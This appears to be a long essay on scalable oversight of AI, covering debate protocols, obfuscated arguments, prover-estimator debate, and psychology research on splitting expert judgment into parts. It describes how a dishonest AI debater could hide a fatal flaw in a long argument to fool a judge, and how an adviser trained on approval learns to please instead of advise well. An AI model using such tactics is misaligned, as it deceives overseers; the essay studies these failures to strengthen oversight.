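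Christiano's answer was roughly that an overseer who is free to reject submissions doesn't need to be able to judge all of them, so long as some are plainly good. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receive one of 6.0000001 inches, you would need precise instruments and a definition of "tall" to decide whether it qualifies, but you can just ask for a taller pile. Similarly, the halting example shows that an overseer can't judge every possible program, but many programs plainly halt, such as those with no loops. Research agendas have no such obvious test, and an overseer who rejects every unclear one might end up with none.

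Wentworth replied that difficult cases won't turn up at random, because an adversary will look for submissions that fool the checker, including ones that don't look borderline. He added that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers needn't catch every error, and that if a missed error carried the death penalty, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that nobody would dare to write papers under that rule either, and that delegating to AI requires only "a meaningful probability" of catching fraud. Both points are reasonable, and which matters more depends on how much damage one missed failure would do. A fair chance of detection is enough to train a system away from cheating on routine work, but it offers little protection if the first undetected failure is ruinous.

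Christiano's best point is that when someone correctly points out a flaw, others can usually confirm it with little effort, and AI systems could point out the flaws. He had looked at entries to a contest for programs that conceal malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone showed them where to look. He agreed that verifying arbitrary software as secure is much harder than writing secure software, because the defender has to check every place where an attacker could have hidden a weakness.

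A specific flaw often has a certificate even when the absence of flaws doesn't. A commenter asked how this helps, since fixing one reported problem after another never gives you a reason to believe that none is left. For that, you would need to believe that the critic could find any serious problem and would report it, which no single confirmed flaw establishes.

Wentworth also doubted Christiano's evidence. If some flaws are hard to recognise even after someone points them out, people will mostly fail to record them as flaws, so we can't infer much from having seen few of them. His example was juries, which are notoriously unreliable even though each side's lawyers point out the problems in the other's case. Christiano replied that difficulty comes in degrees. We can look for flaws that took ten or a hundred hours to confirm, or that only specialists could confirm, and in software anyone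 who doubts a reported weakness can wait for someone to exploit it. This seems a good answer for software, because if unrecognisable flaws were common there, we should also see plenty of nearly unrecognisable ones. It applies less well to strategy.

### How a debate handles "no flaw exists"

In a debate, an opponent has the job of finding the flaw. Say Alice proposes $x$, Bob replies with $y$, and a judge running the program $H$ decides whether Alice's proposal survives. Alice can win exactly when

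$$\exists x\,\forall y.\; H(q,x,y)=1.$$

Bob's turn covers the "for all" part, since Alice's proposal has to survive every reply he could make. Each further exchange adds another "there exists" and "for all". Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in the class PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play gives the right answer in a debate whose number of turns grows polynomially with the length of the question. PSPACE contains every question that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and it is thought to be far larger than NP.

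One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice says there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are actually 172. The judge asks her to split the count between the lower and upper halves of the range. The true counts are 97 and 75, so if Alice's counts add up to 173, at least one must be wrong. Say she gives 97 and 76. Bob disputes the upper count, Alice has to split her 76 in the same way, and after ten halvings they disagree about a single number. The judge then tests whether that number is prime, having done nothing harder than addition until then.

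The whole count forms a tree with 1,024 leaves, and the debate follows a single path down it. The path is informative because Bob chose it. If he is as good at finding false branches as anyone could be, and he couldn't find one anywhere, there probably isn't one.

This depends on Bob knowing the correct counts at every level, which is easy with 1,024 numbers. With $2^n$ numbers, the best method Irving and colleagues cited takes time that grows exponentially with $n$, and their theorem assumes that both debaters have enough computing power to run it. They described the theorem as an analogy and didn't expect practical systems to handle all of PSPACE.

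The theorem also lets us choose the judge after we know the problem. For a question about primes, we can choose a judge that can test for primality. We can't design human judges to fit the problem, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a given person is good enough for a given question.

### The difficulty of the leaves

Harth, who explained intuition in terms of mental primitives, also worked out a formal version of debate in which the human is fixed from the start. For a particular human $h$, every statement $s$ has a difficulty $d_h(s)$, on a scale where 1 is the hardest that $h$ can verify directly. The honest debater chooses a tree $T$, which contains an explanation for each statement the opponent might challenge. The opponent chooses a path $p$ down the tree, and $d_h(p)$ is the difficulty of the statement at its end. Debate can handle the question only if

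$$\min_{T}\;\max_{p\in T}\; d_h(p)\le 1.$$

The honest debater picks the tree whose hardest leaf is as easy as possible, and the opponent steers the debate to that leaf. Suppose a tree has a hundred leaves, 99 with a difficulty of 0.2 and one with a difficulty of 1.3. The average difficulty is only about 0.21, but the debate will end on the hardest leaf, which the judge can't verify.

Harth proved an equivalent condition that is perhaps easier to picture. It uses a set that starts with all the statements $h$ can verify directly and grows in stages. Each stage adds every statement that someone can explain entirely in terms of statements already in the set. Ideal debate can handle a question exactly when its correct answer enters the set at some stage. This guarantees that an honest debater can win, but it doesn't rule out that a dishonest one could win too. The equivalence fails if the debaters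 are imperfect.

Because $d_h$ depends on $h$, one judge may be able to verify a statement that another never can. For example, someone who has worked in a field for twenty years may be able to tell directly whether a line of research is nearly exhausted. If nobody can explain that statement in terms of easier ones, a newcomer can't verify it, no matter how well the debaters perform.

### Obfuscated arguments

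*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what can go wrong because real debaters have limited time and ability. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people about physics problems and fixed several weaknesses in the rules. For example, a dishonest debater could list true claims that were misleading together, so Barnes and Christiano let the honest debater dispute whether the claims supported the answer. They found no fix for obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often construct a long argument containing a fatal error that neither debater could find in a reasonable time.

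They gave a recipe for such arguments in formal logic. To defend a false claim $F$, a debater chooses some statement $A$ that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both "$A$" and "$A$ implies $F$". One of these must be false, but an honest opponent who doesn't know whether $A$ is true can't say which. Splitting each of them in the same way gives four claims, of which exactly one is false. After ten rounds the argument has 1,024 steps, and still only one is false. The opponent knows that the conclusion is wrong, but can only say that each step has a small chance of being false.

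Barnes and Christiano also used RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes nobody knows. The honest debater says that the number has factors and cites a primality test, with a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and claims that there is no factor below $X$ and none above it. To say which claim is false, the honest debater would have to locate a factor. Barnes and Christiano acknowledged that a judge might well find this argument suspicious, but they thought the dishonest arguments about physics were much harder to tell from honest ones.

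The judge could also check steps at random. Suppose 10 of an argument's 1,000 steps contain flaws, and the judge has time for 20. The chance of hitting at least one flaw is about

$$1-0.99^{20}\approx 18\%.$$

If a 1,000-step argument has only one flawed step, checking 20 steps at random finds it 2% of the time. If ten steps are flawed, a 95% chance of finding at least one takes about 260 checks, more than a quarter of the argument. But if 100 steps have to be wrong before the conclusion fails, 20 checks will catch a false conclusion about 88% of the time. Random checks are therefore useful for arguments that can survive a few errors, but nearly useless for long arguments in which every step is essential.

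An honest argument can look just like an obfuscated one. It may be long, with every step essential, and the dishonest debater can object that there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano noted that the honest debater may know the opponent would have been able to find any such mistake, yet have no way to convey this to the judge, because the knowledge is "an intuition based on seeing many examples".

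The same thing can happen when the honest debater is attacking. In the discussion of *Debate update*, a commenter proposed that the honest side could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The reply was that the reasons for suspicion may be hard to defend. A physicist who has solved many problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will come out clean. That feeling is evidence, often good evidence, but when the judge asks what supports it, the physicist can point only to those past problems. The conclusion of the reply was that debate probably doesn't work well for knowledge that comes from finding patterns in data.

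This is Polanyi's tacit knowledge again, but the honest side now needs it to criticise an answer rather than find one. Barnes and Christiano thought that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write down a justification that a layperson could check at every step.

Obfuscation also limits what debate can do in theory. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have to work in polynomial time, we can trust only conclusions in MA, which is roughly NP with a checker who may use random choices. The argument for such a conclusion has to be short enough for someone to write out in full.

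### Human judgment as an oracle

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, accepted that restriction and asked how little human effort would then be enough. They modeled a computation as a set of instructions that may consult an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. They needed the oracle to stand for human judgment because people can't write down the rule they use to decide, for instance, whether a contract clause is fair.

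The oracle rules out some of the field's best tools. Complexity theorists had already shown that a single powerful but untrustworthy prover can convince a weak verifier of any true statement in PSPACE. That proof turns the computation into algebra, which fails if some steps are calls to a black box such as the oracle. Adding a second, competing prover avoids this problem.

In the basic protocol, Alice writes out a record of the whole computation, including the answer she says the human would give at each call for human judgment. Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong, and the verifier checks only that step, with at most one question to a real person. If the computation takes $T$ steps, an honest debater needs time proportional to about $T\log T$, little more than the computation itself takes, and can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments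 stays constant however long the computation is. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), which studies a version of this protocol, points out that the protocol extends oversight to computations the verifier couldn't feasibly carry out.

Alice can't obfuscate, because the complete argument is on the page and Bob can go through it line by line. But this requires a complete argument to exist, in steps that people could check given enough time. Someone who bases a conclusion on long experience of similar cases has no such argument to write down.

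People also disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the model to an oracle that answers at random, as if each question went to a randomly chosen person. The protocol then works only if small changes in the oracle's probabilities can't change the final result by much. An average over a large population meets this condition, but whether an odd or even number of people said yes does not, because a single mistaken answer reverses the result.

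Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions exclude studies with clear flaws in their methods, and deciding whether a flaw is clear takes judgment. Alice drops a study and estimates that three quarters of raters would call it flawed. If Bob disputes this, actual raters are asked, and Alice wins if their answers come close enough to her estimate. The debate therefore settles what raters would say about the study, which within the model is also the correct answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues were aware that human judgment is fallible, and listed an oracle that gets some questions wrong as an open problem.

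### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces a later protocol that tries to deal with obfuscation without requiring anyone to write out the whole argument. In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice breaks her claim into a few subclaims, and Bob gives a probability for each. Alice then picks one where she thinks Bob's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down the same way. In the last round, the protocol compares Bob's probability with a human judgment. Alice earns a reward only if she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's errors, and the reward grows with the size of the error.

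Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that each has a 10% chance of being the false one. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob was off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again at the next level, he will be off by about 0.01. Alice can't exploit a flaw that she can't find herself. In general, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth on average, without using much more computing power than she does.

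This partly helps the physicist with a hunch. Bob can express a suspicion as a low probability without saying where it came from. If the suspicion is unreasonable, Alice can penalize him for it further down the tree.

Bob can defeat an honest Alice's correct argument by being slightly too doubtful about many of its subclaims at once. To prevent this, her argument has to be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion drawn from those answers has at most a probability $\rho\epsilon$ of changing. A smaller $\rho$ means a more stable argument.

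The paper's example is a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so $\rho=4$ however many studies there are. By contrast, a chain of $q$ steps that must all be true has $\rho=q$. With 1,000 steps, a doubt of 0.1% about each could overturn the conclusion. The number of debates needed before training gives a useful signal grows roughly as $\rho^d$, where $d$ is the number of levels in the tree. Four levels would take on the order of 16 debates at $\rho=2$ and 10,000 at $\rho=10$.

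If the only available argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it even if it is correct. Stability therefore affects how useful the protocol is, but the protection against false arguments doesn't depend on it. That protection holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still get an individual question wrong.

The first version of the paper contained an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and joined the paper as authors. The revised version of July 2026 also jokingly thanks Lean, a program that checks proofs, for rejecting one author's incomplete understanding of earlier versions. Experts in verification had missed the error, but other people could confirm it once it was found, much as Christiano would have predicted, and it helped that the claim was mathematical.

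Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that important questions divide into two groups. Some depend on every step being correct, as mathematical proofs do, and a program like Lean could check those. Others rest on a lot of noisy evidence, and stable debates could handle them. Some strategic questions belong in the second group. If fifteen loosely related findings favour a research direction, the case for it can hold even if two of them are wrong. But many strategies depend on one or two uncertain bets, and if those bets are wrong, more evidence on the other points won't help.

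### Doing without the opponent

Debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, at least one of which argues for the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt these assumptions and ask whether a single untrusted system could prove its answer to a person. Earlier work had shown that no method can do this for all computations that consult an oracle, because when the result depends on every oracle answer, the verifier must check them all.

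Chen and colleagues show that the verifier can spot-check the human judgments if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small fraction $\epsilon$ of those judgments change. The number of checks grows roughly as $1/\epsilon$. If the result survives changes to any 1% of the judgments, a few hundred checks might be enough, even if the whole computation involves millions. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) also covers only robust computations, to get around the same obstacle. Like stability in prover-estimator debate, robustness means that no small group of judgments can decide the outcome.

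Chen and colleagues think this is a natural requirement, because a conclusion that a few human errors could reverse isn't worth much. Where a task isn't robust, they suggest making it so by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer of several people. This works well against careless slips, but not when everyone makes the same mistake, as when reviewers trained in one tradition all undervalue work from another.

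*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a checker who can also make mistakes. A person tests an AI's claim with random checks, rejects it at the first failure, and accepts it after enough passes. In the earlier example, where 1% of the argument's steps are flawed, a person who carries out each check correctly 99% of the time needs about 300 passes in a row to keep the chance of accepting the bad argument below 5%. But a sound argument can also fail any check by mistake, and after 300 checks its guaranteed chance of acceptance in the model is only about 5%. The real chance may be higher, since not every mistake leads to a rejection. Adding checks therefore doesn't necessarily make the process better, even when each check is simple.

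Zhang and colleagues apply their model to the claim that a conference schedule never requires a speaker to be in two places at once. The organiser can check any pair of sessions against fixed records. The model covers only statements that are definitely true or false, and the person checking must know in advance how likely a check is to expose a false one. A claim that the conference has a good programme would meet neither condition.

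### When a leaf is itself a holistic judgment

Suppose a debate about a research proposal comes down to the statement "these early results are promising enough to justify two more years", and neither side can break it down further. In Harth's terms, the theorem's guarantee now depends on whether the statement's difficulty is below 1 for this judge. An experienced researcher may be able to judge it, in which case the debate will have helped a great deal, because the researcher had to consider one question instead of reading the whole proposal. For an official without that experience, the condition fails and the theorem guarantees nothing.

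The models with an oracle seem to avoid this problem because the oracle always answers, but as Zhang and colleagues observe, they treat human judgments as defining what is correct. If the official's opinion is the oracle, the protocol will efficiently produce the conclusion the official would have reached, including any mistakes. That may be acceptable for the caffeine review, where trained raters can largely agree on what a serious flaw in a study looks like. But good researchers often disagree about whether a field deserves two more years, and there is no particular reason to think the most common answer is right. Debate can help a good judge check far more work than they could read, but it depends on already having a good judge.

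Robustness and stability would help if the case for the proposal rested on many such judgments with independent errors, but not if it rested on a single judgment, because no others could compensate for an error in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also list systematic errors in human input among the problems their protocol doesn't solve. In 2025, Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving sketched a debate-based safety case that excludes questions involving value judgments.

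All protocols that break a question into parts need an explicit rule for combining the answers, such as adding up the primes in two halves of a range or taking the majority of a set of studies. A holistic judgment has no such rule, so the question can't be split and the judge has to answer it directly.

Irving and colleagues anticipated this in 2018. They wrote that debate works perfectly when a simple operation like addition combines the considerations, that it isn't clear what happens otherwise, and that the result might not hold if people can't formalise their criteria. Debaters can still give the judge relevant information, which may well improve the judge's decision. No theorem guarantees that improvement, though, and Irving and colleagues proposed testing for it by having human experts debate in front of people who know less.

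## Experiments that split a holistic judgment into parts

Experts who can't state a rule for combining the parts of a judgment may still be following one, and an outsider could find it. Psychologists have studied this since the 1950s by comparing judgments people make in one go with judgments that they or a formula build from parts. Splitting a judgment often helps but sometimes does harm, depending largely on where the list of parts comes from.

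### Teaching novices to sex chicks

Chick sexers are often cited as an example of people who know more than they can explain. Egg producers want to remove male chicks soon after hatching, long before the sexes look different. A professional opens the chick's vent, looks for about half a second and decides. Professionals can sort 1,000 chicks an hour this way with over 98% accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that expert sexers claim that in many cases they have no idea how they do it.

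Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, looked for the rule that separates male chicks from females. Biederman, a psychologist, had studied a published set of photographs on and off for almost twenty years without finding it. He and Shiffrar then interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the part of each photograph that mattered. He circled a swelling about the size of a pinhead. Once they knew where to look, they saw that it bulges outwards in males and is flat or concave in females. They sketched the two shapes for Carlson, who agreed that this was the difference.

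Next they showed 18 of the photographs to 36 students and academics with no experience of the task, who were right 60.5% of the time. Some of them then spent about a minute reading a page that explained where to look and what shapes to look for, and their score rose to 84%. Another 16 took the test twice without the page and scored 59% the first time and 54% the second. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years in the job, scored 72% on the same photographs.

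The pattern of mistakes is better evidence than the scores. Before the instruction, how hard novices found a picture was only weakly correlated with how hard professionals found it (0.21). Afterwards the correlation was 0.82, so the novices tended to get the same pictures wrong as the professionals. This suggests that the novices had learned much of what the professionals were using from the page of instruction.

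Learning the simple rule didn't turn the novices into professional chick sexers. The photographs came from a set made to illustrate rare and difficult types, and a sexer with a live chick can press on the swelling to see its shape better. The novices also hadn't learned to handle a chick, and the rule doesn't cover every case. The professionals said they had reached 95% accuracy within about ten weeks, but had then spent years learning unusual types because some hatcheries demanded 99%. For those types, they probably matched each bird to ones they remembered.

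Still, the experts' judgment turned out to rest largely on a feature that anyone can check, even though they couldn't explain it. An overseer therefore can't assume that an intuition has no explicit basis just because the person who has it can't state one. But Biederman and Shiffrar had two advantages. Carlson could show them where to look, and every chick has a sex, which a sexer can confirm by cutting the bird open. Someone who interviewed an experienced research director might also get a list of features that good agendas share, but they would have no set of agendas of known quality to test it on.

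### Formulas against expert judgment

Many more studies compare experts with formulas. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which an expert and a simple statistical formula had predicted the same thing, such as how well students would do or whether parolees would offend again. In nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the expert. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of health and behaviour. The formula was clearly better in 63, the expert in 8, and the other 65 were roughly even. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate, and the experts' experience made no consistent difference.

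These formulas don't have to be sophisticated. Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, described the admissions committee of a psychology department at the University of Oregon. Its ratings of applicants had a correlation of only 0.19 with the ratings that the faculty gave the same students a few years later. Dawes then took three facts from each file, namely test scores, undergraduate grades and the quality of the applicant's college. He put them on a common scale and added them up with equal weights:

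$$\text{score} = z_1 + z_2 + z_3.$$

This sum had a correlation of 0.48 with the later ratings. Even a formula fitted to the committee's own decisions, with a correlation of 0.25, predicted those ratings better than the committee did, because it applied the same standard to every file and the members didn't.

The committee had evidently been looking at useful information but combining it badly. Dawes thought this was typical, and that experts are much better at selecting information and putting it into a usable form than at combining it. So the evidence supports having the expert decide what to look at, and often rate some of it by eye, while a formula does the adding up.

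Meehl also pointed out a limit to formulas. Suppose a formula accurately predicts which evenings a professor will go to the cinema, but tonight the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. Experts who are free to overrule a formula tend to find such exceptions too often, which is one reason formulas do better over many cases. But people propose a new line of research because it differs from earlier work, so the most important fact about it may well be one that no earlier case contained.

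The comparisons also required researchers to have hundreds of patients or students of the same kind and to learn later what became of each. Even then, the outcome could be debatable. The faculty ratings that Dawes predicted, for example, were themselves overall impressions, and they covered only applicants whom the department had admitted.

### When giving reasons makes a judgment worse

The best-known evidence on the other side is an experiment with strawberry jam. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students taste and rate five jams, and compared their ratings with those of experts. Some students first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam, and the others did not. *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract in The MIT Press Reader from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, reports that students who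 hadn't analysed their reasons agreed fairly well with the experts, with a correlation of 0.55. For those who had, the correlation was 0.11.

The second experiment is closer to what an overseer might do. Wilson and Schooler had 243 students choose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course, much as a reviewer fills in a scoring form. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler thought that people who look for reasons settle on those that come easily to mind, which may not be the ones that matter. They also thought that people who rate many attributes find something to like and dislike about every option, so the options start to look alike.

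Newell and Shanks doubt that the jam study shows as much as its fame suggests. Most students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them, so they may have been explaining tastes they no longer remembered well. In an early version, five students wrote their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few to settle the question. The students' ratings also matched the reasons they wrote, perhaps because they expected the experimenters to check for consistency.

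No direct replication of the jam study seems to have appeared. Researchers have mostly tested a bolder claim, that people choose better after a distraction than after careful thought because the unconscious mind keeps weighing the options. In an early experiment, 60% of people who had been doing anagrams picked the best of four imaginary cars, compared with 25% of those who had been thinking about the cars. Many laboratories failed to reproduce this. *On making the right choice* (2015) reports an attempt with nearly 400 participants, in which about 60% chose the best option whether or not they had deliberated. This is evidence against the idea that thinking is harmful in general, but it doesn't directly test Wilson and Schooler's narrower claim that listing reasons is harmful for some choices.

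Other work suggests that the effect of explicit reasoning depends on the task. In *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, McMackin and Slovic (2000) found that explicit reasoning made people's judgments less accurate on a task the paper calls intuitive and more accurate on one it calls analytic. When Wilson and LaFleur (1995) asked people to analyse their reasons before predicting their own behaviour, the predictions became less accurate but people became more confident in them, which should worry anyone who has to sign off on advice.

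The jam and chick studies can be reconciled because the students with the jam made up their own criteria on the spot, whereas the novices with the photographs received one that an expert had pointed to. The jam experts also worked from parts. JoVE, a journal of filmed experiments, describes how the five jams came from a ranking by trained panelists for the magazine *Consumer Reports*, and such panelists score characteristics like sweetness and aroma separately. So it seems that people can split such a judgment without making it worse if they have learned which parts to attend to. An untrained overseer who fills in a form they designed themselves is more like the students in the jam study.

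### Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition

If some intuitions can't be split into parts, an overseer needs another way to decide which of them to trust. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in expert judgment, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, had studied firefighters and nurses who made excellent decisions they couldn't explain. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough for observable signs to indicate what will happen, and the person must have practiced in it for a long time with prompt, clear feedback.

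Chick sexing meets both conditions about as well as any job could. The swelling is a reliable sign, trainees work under experts who check their birds, and hatcheries kept careful records because they paid by the number of chicks correctly sexed. Klein's firefighters see many fires and soon find out whether a floor holds. Kahneman and Klein contrasted the firefighters with stock pickers and long-range political forecasters, who may learn very little even from a lifetime of experience. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, because people feel just as sure of intuitions they formed in an irregular environment.

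People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was renowned for spotting typhoid before any symptoms appeared. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands between them, and he was nearly always right because he was spreading the disease himself. Similarly, a research director who gives a favourite project the best staff and most of the budget may help it succeed, and then take its success as confirmation that the choice was right.

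Research strategy meets both conditions poorly. A director may make only a dozen large decisions in a career, and the feedback on each is slow and incomplete. Smaller decisions meet them better, and someone who has run several hundred experiments may have a well-trained sense of which ones will fail. Kahneman and Klein noted that the same professional can have skill at some tasks and none at others, so an overseer has to consider the person's skill at the particular judgment rather than their general standing.

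The same test applies to an AI adviser. A model can get far more practice than a person on tasks with quick results, so its hunches about which change will make a program run faster may deserve a good deal of trust. For multi-year strategy, it has no more outcomes to learn from than anyone else. If developers train it on whether people like its advice, it gets prompt and clear feedback about what people like, but not about whether the advice works.

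The conditions that let people develop good intuitions are much the same as the conditions for using a formula. Kahneman and Klein thought a formula needs, among other things, a list of variables we have reason to think is adequate, a measurable outcome, and a collection of similar cases. The overseer most needs a substitute for expert intuition when nobody has had the feedback to develop it, but then the data for building and testing a formula are usually missing too.

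Splitting the judgment may still help there by making a person look at everything before forming a view. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman describes the interviews he designed for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers had been forming a general impression of each recruit, which predicted almost nothing. Kahneman had them ask factual questions about six traits and score each trait before going on to the next. The interviewers disliked this, so he added a last step in which they closed their eyes, imagined the recruit as a soldier and gave an overall score. The sum of the six scores predicted performance much better than the old interviews had, and the overall score did just as well as the sum. The interviewers' intuition had become useful once they collected the right information first. But somebody had to choose the six traits, and the army could later check the scores against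 how the recruits had done.

### Ought's experiments with isolated workers

None of these studies tested decomposed oversight itself, where each person sees only a fragment. Ought set out to test this. In its July 2018 *Progress update*, it asks whether people can answer difficult questions when the work is split into small pieces among "individual agents who don't know the big picture".

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an early project in which people took turns at hard mathematical programming puzzles. Each person had a few minutes to read the notes that earlier people had left in a shared document, work on the problem and add notes of their own. One participant reported that the notes were mostly useless, and that people spent their turns catching up or repeating work until somebody ignored the document and solved the whole problem alone. A project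 member commented under the write-up that the results showed little about the larger question, since the puzzles, the teams or the software might each have caused the difficulties.

Ought then moved from splitting up the task to splitting up the evaluation, which its chief executive described as the biggest change in the programme at the time. People now only had to check a conclusion, as in the reply to the objection from intuition, but each of them saw one small piece of the case for it.

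In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) split judgments about Roger Ebert's film reviews into steps. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false, and had to argue for it either way. The argument consisted of a few subclaims, each supported by short quotations. A second expert picked quotations that counted against each step. The judges never saw the review. Some saw the subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was if all of them were true. Others saw one subclaim and its quotations. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

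The 49 arguments contained 207 steps, and at least four people judged each step. At its best the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time. This lean towards rejection suits a method meant to catch bad arguments. But Ought chose the cut-off for passing a step after seeing the data. The same procedure gave 55% for judges who saw the claim without any evidence and were plainly guessing. Two other cut-offs lowered the method's accuracy to 59% and 55%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step. A simpler version, with quotations but no subclaims, reached 65%, so it isn't clear that splitting the argument further added anything.

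One mistake involved the claim that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The four subclaims said that the reviewer discussed the film's politics, discussed its criticism of Chinese communism, described its reception, and was excited that it was spreading. Each seemed to support the claim, but the reviewer was glad that the film's artistic treatment of history was spreading. No subclaim covered that difference, and the judges didn't notice. Ought examined nine false claims that had passed one of the looser cut-offs, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked missing evidence of this kind.

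True claims failed for a different reason. Of the twelve that the method wrongly rejected, six had evidence that was ambiguous or indirect. One review, for example, spent a paragraph describing a film's heroine, who puts up with a racist at work, a truck belching smoke and a stranger who gives away the plot of her book. The paragraph makes the film sound good, but no sentence in it says so, and no short quotation would show it. Someone who read the whole review would have no trouble telling that it was positive.

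Some of this was due to the rules, which let the second expert answer only with quotations, so that expert couldn't point out that something was missing. Ought proposed letting the expert write out an objection, as a debate would allow. It also expected deeper trees to cope better with indirect evidence, but it hadn't tested either change.

Defenders of factored cognition think trials like these are weak evidence about the very large trees in the proposals. If each worker can ask two subquestions and the process is repeated 100 times, it approximates a tree with $2^{100}$ workers, or about $10^{30}$. The workers would also be copies of one model, so developers could work out an elaborate way of dividing up problems once and give it to every copy, while Ought's volunteers had to improvise. Ought also deliberately chose hard tasks, because success on those would have been the most useful. One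 defender already had doubts before the relay began, and guessed that a certain puzzle would take more than 1,500 people working ten minutes each, and probably wouldn't get solved unless one of them could do it alone.

A critic answered that large organisations usually have worse coordination problems than small ones, and that anybody can rescue a failed idea by supposing that it works at a size nobody has tried. An argument with five steps can't refute a proposal about $10^{30}$ workers, but human trials don't support the proposal either. More workers would also help with only some of the failures. They could divide a complicated step into simpler ones, but it is less obvious that they would notice a consideration that nobody had put in the tree.

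### Who can write a good rubric

Developers now routinely split judgments when they grade long AI answers, using a rubric of separate criteria with points for each instead of one overall score. For OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health, such as whether the answer tells the user to call an ambulance. A model then decided which criteria each answer met. On a set of common criteria, it agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another.

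*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of a model, one trained with a grader that gave each answer a single overall score and one trained with a grader that had a rubric for each question. The version trained with rubrics did up to about 30% better on *HealthBench*. That test is itself a set of rubrics, which somewhat favoured this version, and the overall scores came from a model rather than an expert. The best results came when the grader read the rubric and then gave one overall score instead of adding up the points. This resembles the method of Kahneman's interviewers, who assessed the parts and then closed their eyes and gave an overall rating.

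Gunjal and colleagues also varied where the rubrics came from. Models wrote rubrics about as useful as people's when given an expert's answer, but worse ones without it. Knowing which criteria matter therefore seems to be a different ability from applying them, and one that depends more on expert knowledge.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks with definite answers. The models judged whether a given item meets a specification, and the same models then had to produce the standard that would sort all the items. In one task, a model saw a list of words and either judged each word separately, for instance on whether it has a double letter, or wrote out all the words that qualify. Scores run from 0 to 1 and fall for both wrong inclusions and omissions. As models in one family grew from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, their score for judging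 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 and their score for writing the list rose from 0.26 to 0.48, so the gap narrowed only from 0.34 to 0.29.

The result was starker in programming, where models that were good at telling correct programs from incorrect ones wrote sets of tests that accepted only 19–42% of the correct programs. The tests often checked for things that the specification didn't require. A rubric can similarly penalise a good answer for lacking something the rubric's author happened to expect.

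Most of these models were fairly small and had to answer without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, could reason, it closed the gap on the word lists almost completely but didn't get better at writing tests. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* suggests that this is because the word lists have a short rule, which the models could state almost perfectly when asked. The programming tasks came with a description and some examples, and writing tests meant working out everything that followed from them. Newer models may well do better at this, but a request for a good research direction comes with even less of a rule.

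The most important finding for oversight is that models reviewing a standard written by someone else noticed wrong entries six or seven times as often as missing ones. Chen and colleagues had planted both kinds of error in lists of acceptable answers and asked the models to find them. In a working system with 43,227 scored items, omissions outnumbered wrong inclusions in the answer keys by ten to one. A reviewer can see a wrong entry on the page and question it, but has to think of a missing one independently. Ought's judges had the same trouble with the film that China banned.

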